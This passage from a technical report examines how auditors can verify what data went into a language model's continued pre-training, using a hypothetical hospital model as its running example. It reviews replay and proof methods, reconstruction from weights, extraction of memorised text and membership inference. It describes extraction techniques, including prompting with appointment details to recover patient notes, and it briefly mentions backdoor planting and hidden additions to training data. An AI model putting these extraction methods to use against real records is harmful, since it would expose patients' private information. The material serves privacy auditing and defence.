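Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. That is nearly as much text as the hospital corpus, but the model is 65 times smaller. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The overfitting was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging. In the smallest Pythia model, it weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Continued pre-training usually ends with a low learning rate too, so its last segments may be the hardest to check.

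The tests exposed several kinds of fake transcript. When Choi and colleagues spliced two training runs together, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. When they added artificial checkpoints to smooth the jump, those checkpoints failed the overfitting test.

### Exact replay

Re-running a segment requires a tolerance ε because different hardware produces slightly different weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to remove these differences. The trainer and the auditor both calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and round the result of each layer. This usually erases the discrepancy, but occasionally the two machines' values fall just on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the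 auditor copies those decisions in close cases.

With the log, training produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. The two parties can then compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the runs diverged.

The largest language model in these experiments was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The method made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. After compression, the log took about 18 MB for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for 10 billion tokens would take about 350 TB, and the log for an 8-billion-parameter model would be larger because its layers produce more numbers to round. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training, which splits a run across many chips, to future work.

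### Cryptographic proofs of training

Exact replay requires the auditor to repeat the run and to see both the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both requirements. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. These commitments are short strings that reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the contents changed. The developer then produces a proof that the training algorithm turns that dataset into those weights.

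*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to decision trees, defines three guarantees. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the model under the stated algorithm. The proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

Checking such a proof takes little time, but producing one is slow because it has to cover all the arithmetic of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier systems. The largest model in that comparison is an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, for which a system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds per training step. At that speed, 9,500 steps would take 97 days, and the hospital's model has about 800 times as many parameters. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network about the same size as the classifier, so proving time depends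 heavily on the network and the proof system.

More recent work produces proofs for LoRA, a form of training that uses less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds at 2,048 tokens. If a step covers one sequence of that length, proving a run over the hospital corpus would take roughly three to five years on one machine. Ordinary continued pre-training updates all the weights, so its proofs would have to cover more arithmetic. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), still describes proofs of training as prototypes.

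Liang and colleagues' system can handle models with 13 billion parameters because it does not prove anything about training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the committed model has on it. An outsider could use this to confirm that a model with secret weights predicts clinical notes well, but not to find out what it was trained on. Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for 512 tokens, but they got this figure by adding separate measurements on artificial inputs, not by timing a complete proof.

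### Why a match does not rule out other data

Suppose the hospital's declared corpus passes the checkpoint tests and the re-runs. A natural argument is that the declared data reproduce the weights, so the developer used nothing else. It needs four premises:

1. The run really started from the declared original model.
2. The segments that the auditor re-ran are representative of the others.
3. The re-run weights match the declared ones.
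4. No run with additional data would have matched as well.

A developer could first train the original model on the psychiatric records and then declare the result as the starting point. A replay of all later training would still match perfectly. Checking that the starting weights match a public release rules this out. The check does not show what the public model was trained on before its release, so the conclusion can cover only the continued run.

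An auditor who re-runs only a few segments can easily miss documents added to just one. If the extra documents are in one of 19 segments and the auditor re-runs three at random, the chance of including that segment is 16%. Large additions make the weights move unusually far, which helps the auditor choose which segments to re-run. But a developer can hide this movement by leaving out as many declared documents as it adds, and then only the test for skipped documents might raise suspicion.

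Hardware noise makes even re-runs on the same data differ, so the auditor has to count anything within the tolerance as a match, including additions whose effect is smaller than the noise. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was about 25 million tokens of computer code, or 5% of one segment, in a run on web text. The 250 documents that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments would total 250,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens each, a hundredth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

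Exact replay deals with this problem, because a single extra letter would almost certainly change the final hash. However, the auditor must repeat every step, and the log gives the developer a little freedom to try different rounding decisions in close cases and keep the version of the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, since every version still comes from the agreed data, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

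It is also hard to rule out that another dataset would have produced the same weights. Deriving the seed from the data makes such a dataset difficult to find, but Choi and colleagues call their tools heuristics and do not prove that finding one is impossible.

It is therefore much easier to prove that a document was in the training data than that it was not. The developer can prove presence by pointing to the document's hash in the committed list, and the auditor can check that the loss on it dropped during the expected segment. (Testing for a document without such a list is a separate problem, covered later.) To prove that a document was absent, the developer has to account for every update to the weights. The overfitting tests can't prove this, because the auditor does not know which undeclared documents to test.

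Some policy proposals depend on proving that a model was not trained on certain data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to developers and would need to check that they had used no other data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem.

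*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that uses randomly sampled checks to prove that a developer did not use a given piece of data. Repeating the checks makes it more likely that at least one catches a false claim, but sampling training steps alone would not be enough for small additions. The 250 planted documents would fit into one of the hospital's 9,500 steps, so an auditor would have to check 95% of the steps for a 95% chance of including that one. The paper adds a compact record of data provenance to the sampled checks and claims formal guarantees for the combination.

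### Working backwards from the weights

If the developer has not disclosed the corpus, an auditor with both sets of weights can still calculate the difference between them. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use this difference to choose texts from a public collection that would have a similar effect. Their method, SELECT, starts from the formula for one step of gradient descent. With original weights θ<sub>0</sub>, learning rate η and a batch of texts B, the new weights are

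$$\theta_f=\theta_0-\eta\sum_{x\in B}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)$$

Here ∇ℓ(x; θ<sub>0</sub>) is the gradient of the loss on text x, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Moving θ<sub>0</sub> to the other side gives

$$\theta_f-\theta_0=-\eta\sum_{x\in B}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)$$

If training took just one step, the negative gradients of the true texts would add up to a vector pointing exactly from the original model to the adapted one. SELECT therefore searches a pool of candidate texts D for a set that does the same:

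$$B^{*}=\arg\max_{B\subseteq D}\ \sum_{x\in B}-\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

The dot product is large when training on a text would push the weights strongly towards the adapted model. (Morris and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but gradient descent requires it.)

Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores works badly, because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the weight difference to be matched is (1, 1). Texts A and B are near-copies that each push the weights by (3, 1), and text C pushes them by (0.5, 2.5). A and B score 4 each and C scores 3, so ranking by score selects A and B. Together they push the weights by (6, 2), which is not in the direction of (1, 1), while A and C push them by (3.5, 3.5), which is. SELECT therefore adds one text at a time, taking into account the combined push of the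 texts already chosen.

A real run has many steps, and the gradients change as the weights do. SELECT approximates the missing intermediate weights with artificial checkpoints on the straight line between the two models. To save computation, it uses only the gradients of the last layer and compresses each to 4,096 numbers.

In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters on 10,000 examples from AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. The fine-tuned model then sorted 10,000 candidate Wikipedia passages into the same categories, and the researchers trained new models on 1,000 of them. Accuracy was 65% with random passages, 80% with passages chosen by SELECT, and only 48% with the passages that had the highest individual scores. Training on the true data gave 88%.

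AG News was the most favourable of the three classification tasks. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, SELECT raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, compared with 88% for the true data. On film reviews, SELECT raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, compared with 81% for the true data.

The experiment closest to continued pre-training used Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on general web text. For the larger model, random selection gave a perplexity of 3.3, SELECT gave 2.3 and the true data gave 2.0.

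These figures measure how well the selected texts substitute for the training data. SELECT did not recover the training documents, and in the AG News experiment it could not have, because the pool contained none of them. In the Llama experiments, the selected texts were barely closer to the training data than random ones, with a vocabulary overlap of about 85% for both. An auditor who applied SELECT to the hospital's model might get published case reports that would train a similar model. Those reports would suggest that the corpus was medical, but they would not be evidence that the hospital had trained on them.

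Morris and colleagues also added the true training examples to the pool. Accuracy and similarity to the real data both improved as the true examples rose from 10% to about 90% of the pool. Random selection would also pick more true examples as their share rose, so the improvement does not by itself show that SELECT can identify them.

### Estimating the mixture

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, try to estimate what share of the training data came from each of several known domains, without identifying any documents. WARP also places artificial checkpoints between the two models, 15 of them in the experiments. At each checkpoint θ̃<sub>t</sub>, it takes example texts from every domain and measures how strongly each would push the weights towards the adapted model:

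$$m_{i,t}=\frac{-\nabla\ell(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t)}{\lVert\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t\rVert}$$

WARP rescales these scores and averages them within each domain, giving each domain a row of 15 numbers. The simple version averages each row and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The more accurate version trains a small neural network to do the conversion, using models that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on known mixtures.

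They tested it on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, each with just over 100 million parameters. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned both models on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples, treating the dataset's categories as domains. They measured the average absolute error in the estimated domain shares. If the true shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and the estimates are 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%, the error is 0.05.

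| Method | Average error, BERT | Average error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting texts whose loss fell during training | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The table gives the best result for each version of WARP. The trained version beat the alternatives on both models, but on GPT-2 its error was only about a third lower than that of guessing equal shares. On BERT, the simple version did worse than counting texts whose loss had fallen.

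For the hospital, WARP would need examples from every domain the auditor wants to measure, and it would give no estimate for psychiatric records if the auditor didn't think to include them. Even with those examples, errors of 5 to 10 percentage points would be too large to distinguish a 1% share from zero. The trained version also needs many additional models with known mixtures (32 in each round of the experiments), though short training runs may be enough.

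Both methods have worked only at a much smaller scale than a typical run of continued pre-training:

| | Largest model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT (Morris and colleagues) | 3 billion parameters | 10,000 examples, at most 640,000 tokens |
| WARP (Huang and colleagues) | just over 100 million parameters | 5,000 examples |
| Invented hospital run | 8 billion parameters | 10 million documents, 10 billion tokens |

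The hospital corpus has about 16,000 times as many tokens as the data in the SELECT experiments. A larger corpus also makes the problem more ambiguous, because SELECT summarises each text's push in 4,096 numbers. With a pool of 10 million candidates, a vast number of different selections would add up to nearly the same total. Huang and colleagues leave large models to future work, and they question whether a straight line between two checkpoints approximates a long, multi-stage training run well.

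### What developers disclose

The forward checks need a declared corpus, and few developers provide one. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 general-purpose models or model groups, from 17 families, on 24 points about pre-training. The scores covered continued pre-training if it was part of the release, but not post-training. The average score was 8.9. The 27 entries with open weights but limited access to the data and code averaged 5.2, and none of them disclosed enough for others to reproduce the data. Most developers reported how much text they used, but only three of the 41 entries met the standard for describing its mix of domains.

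Newer releases were often less informative. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the new release said that it still applied, so a lower score does not mean that the developer withdrew information. An auditor trying to establish which data went into a later version would face the same gap. The sample leaves out specialised models such as the hospital's and mostly covers models with a technical report, so it probably over-represents better-documented models.

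The law requires much less disclosure than an auditor would need to re-run a segment. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, covering the main sources and types of data but not individual documents. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. For a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that means more than 3 trillion further tokens, over 300 times the size of the hospital corpus. A company above the threshold has to summarise only the data it added.

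California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, has no such threshold. It requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training datasets, including whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining it. But it does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a hospital group that built a model only for its own doctors would not have to post a summary.

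## Memorisation: which training text the model can reproduce

Language models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. An auditor can therefore sometimes learn from a model's output whether a particular document, such as one patient's letter, was in the training corpus, which they cannot learn from a public summary of the corpus. Researchers measure memorisation in several ways, and a passage can count as memorised on one measure but not on another.

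### Four definitions

Most tests use discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. The model usually generates by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. The tester must already have the text, so the method suits a hospital checking its own model better than an outsider looking for unknown records.

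An outsider can instead use unrelated prompts, collect a large amount of output and look for training text in it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Milad Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and counted the outputs that shared at least 50 tokens with the training data. This method needs no prefix from the training data, but it does need something to compare the output with, because a convincing patient letter could be real or invented.

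Deployed models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability. For a passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of j tokens, the chance of producing the exact suffix in one attempt is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}p_\theta\left(z_t\mid z_{<t}\right)$$

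The logarithm of p<sub>z</sub> is the suffix's log-likelihood under the chosen sampling settings, so an auditor with token probabilities can calculate it without generating anything. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the number of attempts n needed for a chance P of at least one success:

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If the model gives each of 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of generating the whole suffix in one attempt, p<sub>z</sub>, is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. A 95% chance of generating it at least once then requires 580 attempts.

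Greedy decoding can miss memorised text that random sampling would reveal. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining token 0.4, but gives a wrong token 0.5 in that position. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token, while random sampling reproduces the whole passage about one time in four.

These measures do not show whether the model can produce a passage because it trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define counterfactual memorisation as the gain that comes from having the document in the training data:

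$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\left[M(A(S'),x)\right]$$

S is a random subset of the corpus that includes document x, S′ is a random subset that excludes it, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. If two models trained with a letter predict 80% and 70% of its tokens, and two trained without it predict 45% and 35%, the letter's score is the difference between the averages, 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. A template letter might score 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, even though every model reproduces it almost perfectly.

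Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Stock-market stories written from a template had a memorisation score of about 0.04, while an announcement in capital letters had a score of 0.65. For the hospital, training 400 models on a quarter of the corpus each would take 100 times the computation of the original run, so an auditor needs a comparison that needs less computation.

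### Testing an adapted model

A practical test of the hospital's model has four steps:

1. Draw letters at random from the corpus, plus a separate set of the records that would do most harm if they leaked. For comparison, collect letters from the same hospital that were never in the training data, such as later ones.
2. Cut a passage from each letter, split it into a prefix and a suffix, and give the prefix to both the original and the adapted model with the same settings.
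3. Compare each output with the real suffix. An exact test might require 30 or 50 identical tokens in a row. An approximate test allows a few edits, so it also catches a letter in which only a date has changed.
4. Subtract the original model's results from the adapted model's, then compare the increase on training letters with the increase on the other letters.

Suppose the adapted model completes 12% of passages from the training letters and 7% of passages from letters it never saw, while the original model completes 1% of both. Continued pre-training has then raised the rate by 11 percentage points on the training letters and 6 points on the unseen ones. The 6-point rise comes from learning the hospital's templates, so only the other 5 points on the training letters come from training on those particular letters. Comparing the adapted model only with the original would not separate these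 two effects, because the models differ by the entire corpus and not by one letter.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, compared several medical models with the general models they were built from. They gave each model 50 tokens of a document, let it write up to 500 more, and looked in its output for at least 30 consecutive tokens that matched the real text.

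| Adapted model | Text | Original model | Adapted model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% |
| Med-Llama-3-8B | Clinical guidelines | 5.77% | 11.33% |
| Meditron-7B | Full research articles | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| Meditron-7B | Abstracts from the MEDLINE database | 0.51% | 0.50% |

Med-Llama-3's original model already reproduced text from the guidelines at half Med-Llama-3's rate. The two models reproduced MEDLINE abstracts at nearly the same rate, perhaps because the original model had already trained on them. Li and colleagues read 400 of the passages that Meditron-7B had reproduced from the guidelines and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer. Approximate and semantic matching flagged up to twice as many outputs as exact matching.

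The baseline also has to match the adapted model in size. Li and colleagues report a rate of 15.32% on hospital notes for Me-LLaMA, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2. But that version of Me-LLaMA had 13 billion parameters and the Llama 2 baseline had 7 billion, so some of the gap may come from size.

Rates from different tests are not comparable. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model exactly completed 42.4% of training prompts after continued pre-training. Those prompts came from an enzyme-labelling task, the target was only 16 tokens long, and the paper gives no figure for the original model.

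### What models reproduce

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, the prompt is longer or the text occurs more often in the data. These are average tendencies, so they can mislead an auditor who cares about a particular document.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of the book, would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that was in the training data of several of the models.

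Only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the rate varied widely between books. Passages that the model had at least a 50% probability of reproducing covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book. At a threshold of 1%, coverage rose to 91%, compared with 0.38% for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to write out nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. The average for the hospital's corpus could likewise be low even if the model reproduces a few letters in full.

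Models can also reproduce training text when the prompt contains none. Barmina and colleagues tested three open models and searched for every output in an index of the full training corpus. When they prompted with ordinary sentences, the longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 for prompts taken from training documents. With no prompt or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as with prompts from training documents, or more, in three of four combinations of model and corpus. Most of that text was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Unprompted sampling is therefore a good way to discover heavily repeated text in an undisclosed corpus, but it is poorly suited to finding a single document such as a patient's letter.

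### How much of the corpus could fit in the weights

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) measured this limit by training models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing particular sequences.

Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions would compress a sequence to 300 bits, the model has stored the other 404. The total stored across all sequences grew with the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels in a different set-up and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

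At 3.6 bits per parameter, the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. More of the corpus would fit if the text is more predictable, because a model that has learned ordinary clinical language needs to store only what it cannot predict from that knowledge. Dividing the loss in nats by 0.693 gives the bits needed per token.

| Assumption about the text | Size of 10 billion tokens | Share that fits at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share at 0.8 bits |
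|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, 4 bytes per token | 320 billion bits | 9% | 2% |
| Loss of 2.1 nats per token | 30 billion bits | 95% | 21% |
| Loss of 0.41 nats per token | 5.9 billion bits | All | All |

The last row uses a loss measured in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). After one pass of adaptation to family doctors' notes, a 9-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.41 nats per token on other patients' notes. Clinical notes are so repetitive that, on this estimate, the model has enough capacity to store the entire hospital corpus. Capacity alone therefore gives an auditor no reason to assume that most records are safe.

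These figures are upper limits, and actual storage is probably far lower. The original model has already used much of its capacity for other text. The capacity experiments used models of at most 20 million parameters and repeated the data many times. In one case, a model was trained on a set of 8 million sequences about 256 times, and Morris and colleagues still expected further training to increase the amount stored. The hospital's model may be trained on most letters only once.

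Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from a 32-token prefix. As the training sets grew, the share they could complete fell until it was almost the same as for passages they had never seen.

### Reproduced text that was not in the training data

When a model reproduces a letter, we can conclude that the letter was in its training data only if the text is too specific to guess and could not have come from any other source.

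Long, distinctive passages usually pass the first test. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran Llama models on four books published after the models' training data ended. In one, a novel, no passage other than the copyright notice and well-known quotations had a probability above a ten-trillionth of 1%. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but these were quotations that appear all over the internet, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

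Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the inference more directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete exactly. Then they deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

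They searched the data for a random selection of these sequences and found near-copies of every one. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the rate fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals, were easy to continue without having seen them.

Someone could deliberately train a model to reproduce a text that never appears intact in its training data. Liu and colleagues made up to 2,000 copies of a recent text and replaced about half of the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original text exactly. An exact search of the training data for any phrase of more than a few words would have found nothing.

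Near-copies have a measurable effect in continued pre-training too. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them into the training data of four small models. They measured memorisation by how well a test could identify the inserted passages, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A version with 10 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced to 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases had an effect mainly through the words they shared with the original.

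If a letter that differs from a patient's letter in a tenth of its tokens has 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, 20 such letters would have the effect of 12 exact copies. The adapted model might then complete the patient's letter without having trained on it. A stronger test of whether it trained on the letter uses a suffix with details that neither the prefix nor the template implies, such as an unusual combination of test results.

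An adapted model can also reproduce text from the original model's training data. Barmina and colleagues compared an English model with a version further trained on 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish. Continued pre-training only modestly reduced word-for-word reproduction of long passages from the original corpus. The remaining third of the tokens came from that corpus, which probably helped the model retain those passages.

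### Training text that does not come out

The opposite inference, that a model did not train on a text it cannot reproduce, is much weaker. Llama 3.1 trained on *Sandman Slim*, but hardly any of it is extractable. Longer prompts help, but even when Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B up to 800 tokens of the Coates book, which was in its training data, it could not reproduce some passages. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a test based on loss identified training passages very accurately although none were extractable. The next section covers these weaker signs of training and how they grow with repetition.

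A test may also fail to reveal memorisation simply because the auditor used the wrong prompt. Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with five kinds of public facts about patients whose notes were in the training data, including age, occupation and marital status. On average, 4.8% of each generated note matched that patient's real notes. When they instead prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's records.

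Even a well-designed test has the same limit as reading a random sample of the corpus. If the hospital tests one passage from each of 1,000 random letters and the model completes none, up to 30,000 of the 10 million letters could still fail the test, at 95% confidence.

### What this means for private records

A hospital should test its model with the information that someone looking for a patient's records might have. The details that worked so well for Ronaghi and colleagues could appear in an appointment reminder. They trained their model for three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, about 1 billion tokens per pass. Many passages appeared more than three times in training because doctors copy text from one note to the next. Of the reproduced passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Removing duplicate documents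 would not remove these repeats if the rest of each note differed.

The 95.9% figure overstates the harm to patients, because 36% of the matching tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. It also lacks a comparison with the original model. On the other hand, a model can reveal a diagnosis without copying a sentence.

Ronaghi and colleagues tested whether the generated notes gave the correct diagnosis for six sensitive conditions, and compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. The average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data when the prompt was appointment details, but there was no difference when it was public facts alone. This is good evidence that the model disclosed information from training and did not merely guess from age and sex.

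An individual disclosure is less certain. When the prompt contained appointment details, every patient the model described as having HIV did have it. But that calculation included only 13 patients without HIV, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 20%. About 1% of the patients in the training data had HIV, and at that prevalence even a 5% false-positive rate would make most such disclosures false.

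Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model before any post-training. Post-training might suppress this kind of output or make the model more willing to answer questions about patients. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content memorised in continued pre-training remained after fine-tuning on medical tasks. A hospital therefore cannot rely on post-training to remove private text, and should repeat the tests on the version its doctors will use.

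## Whether a document or a collection was in the training data

Even when a model cannot reproduce a document, training on it may have made its wording slightly more probable. Membership inference tests for this smaller effect to decide whether the document was in the training data. Documents in the training data are called members, and all others non-members.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied whether a tester who has one record and can query a model can tell if the record was in its training data. They attacked classifiers, including some trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where membership alone is sensitive.

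An auditor of the hospital's language model might ask whether the training data included a single letter, such as one from a patient who refused consent, or a collection, such as psychiatric records that the developer left off its declared list. The evidence needed is much harder to get for a single letter.

### Scoring a document

Most tests start from the log-probability the model gives each token. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares several statistics computed from these log-probabilities. Suppose a passage has ten tokens with log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3, −4.0, −0.2, −2.6, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1.

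The loss test uses the average log-probability, which is −0.80 nats per token, and treats values nearer zero as evidence of membership. Min-K% averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities. With K set to 20, these are the two tokens at −4.0 and −2.6, and the score is −3.3. This is meant to work because an unfamiliar document usually contains a few very improbable words, and training on the document would have made them more probable.

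Both scores are high for a template letter under any model that has learned clinical language. A reference model, which has not trained on the document, helps to correct for this. The log-likelihood ratio, or reference ratio, subtracts the reference model's average from the target model's:

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

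If the reference model gives the same passage −0.95 nats per token, the ratio is +0.15. The zlib ratio is a correction that takes less computation. It divides the passage's log-likelihood by the passage's compressed size, using ordinary file compression, since repetitive text compresses well.

### The comparison an outsider lacks

An accusation based on such a score has three steps:

1. The letter has a high score under the adapted model.
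2. A model that had not trained on the letter would rarely give it such a high score.
3. The adapted model therefore probably trained on the letter.

Step 2 is a claim about the test's false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider cannot establish this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it directly would require many control runs without the letter, but an outsider does not know the rest of the training data and could not afford the runs.

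For comparison, testers usually use documents known not to be in the training data, often because the documents appeared after the data was collected. But newer documents differ from older ones in ways that have nothing to do with the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrated this with "blind" classifiers, which use the documents' text but never query the model. On all eight benchmark datasets examined, a blind classifier beat the best published membership test.

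One of these datasets, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best membership test identified 43.2% of members. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model, identified 94.7%, and looking for dates in the text identified 52.3%. Another dataset compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. Even with dates this close, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", which came out that month. A classifier that didn't use the model identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the best membership test.

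These results leave open whether the membership tests can detect membership, because the benchmarks do not separate membership from date. The hospital's auditor would have the same problem with letters written after the training run, which may mention new drugs and staff or use new templates.

Zhang and colleagues raise two further objections that apply even if the comparison documents look the same. The first is that a false-positive rate measured on other documents may be wrong for the document in question. Suppose models not trained on a certain letter give it a high score half the time, by chance, and give every other letter a low score. A test on the other letters would find no false positives, but the true rate for this letter is 50%.

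The other objection is to using unpublished drafts as non-members, as some researchers have proposed. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because so many other people have written about Harry Potter. Likewise, a model that never trained on a discharge letter might assign a higher probability to its final version than to a draft, because it trained on a family doctor's notes that quote the final version.

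Membership tests look less accurate on benchmarks with better-matched members and non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the open training data of OLMo 2, a family of models from Ai2, and matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. A word-counting classifier could not tell the groups apart (an AUC of 0.50). The best of 18 membership tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42.

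### One training stage, run twice

Banaei and colleagues made the comparison that an outsider normally can't make, using OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. Ai2 pre-trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on another 50 billion, a stage that closely resembles continued pre-training. Ai2 has released the data, the code, the checkpoints and the random seed that set the data order.

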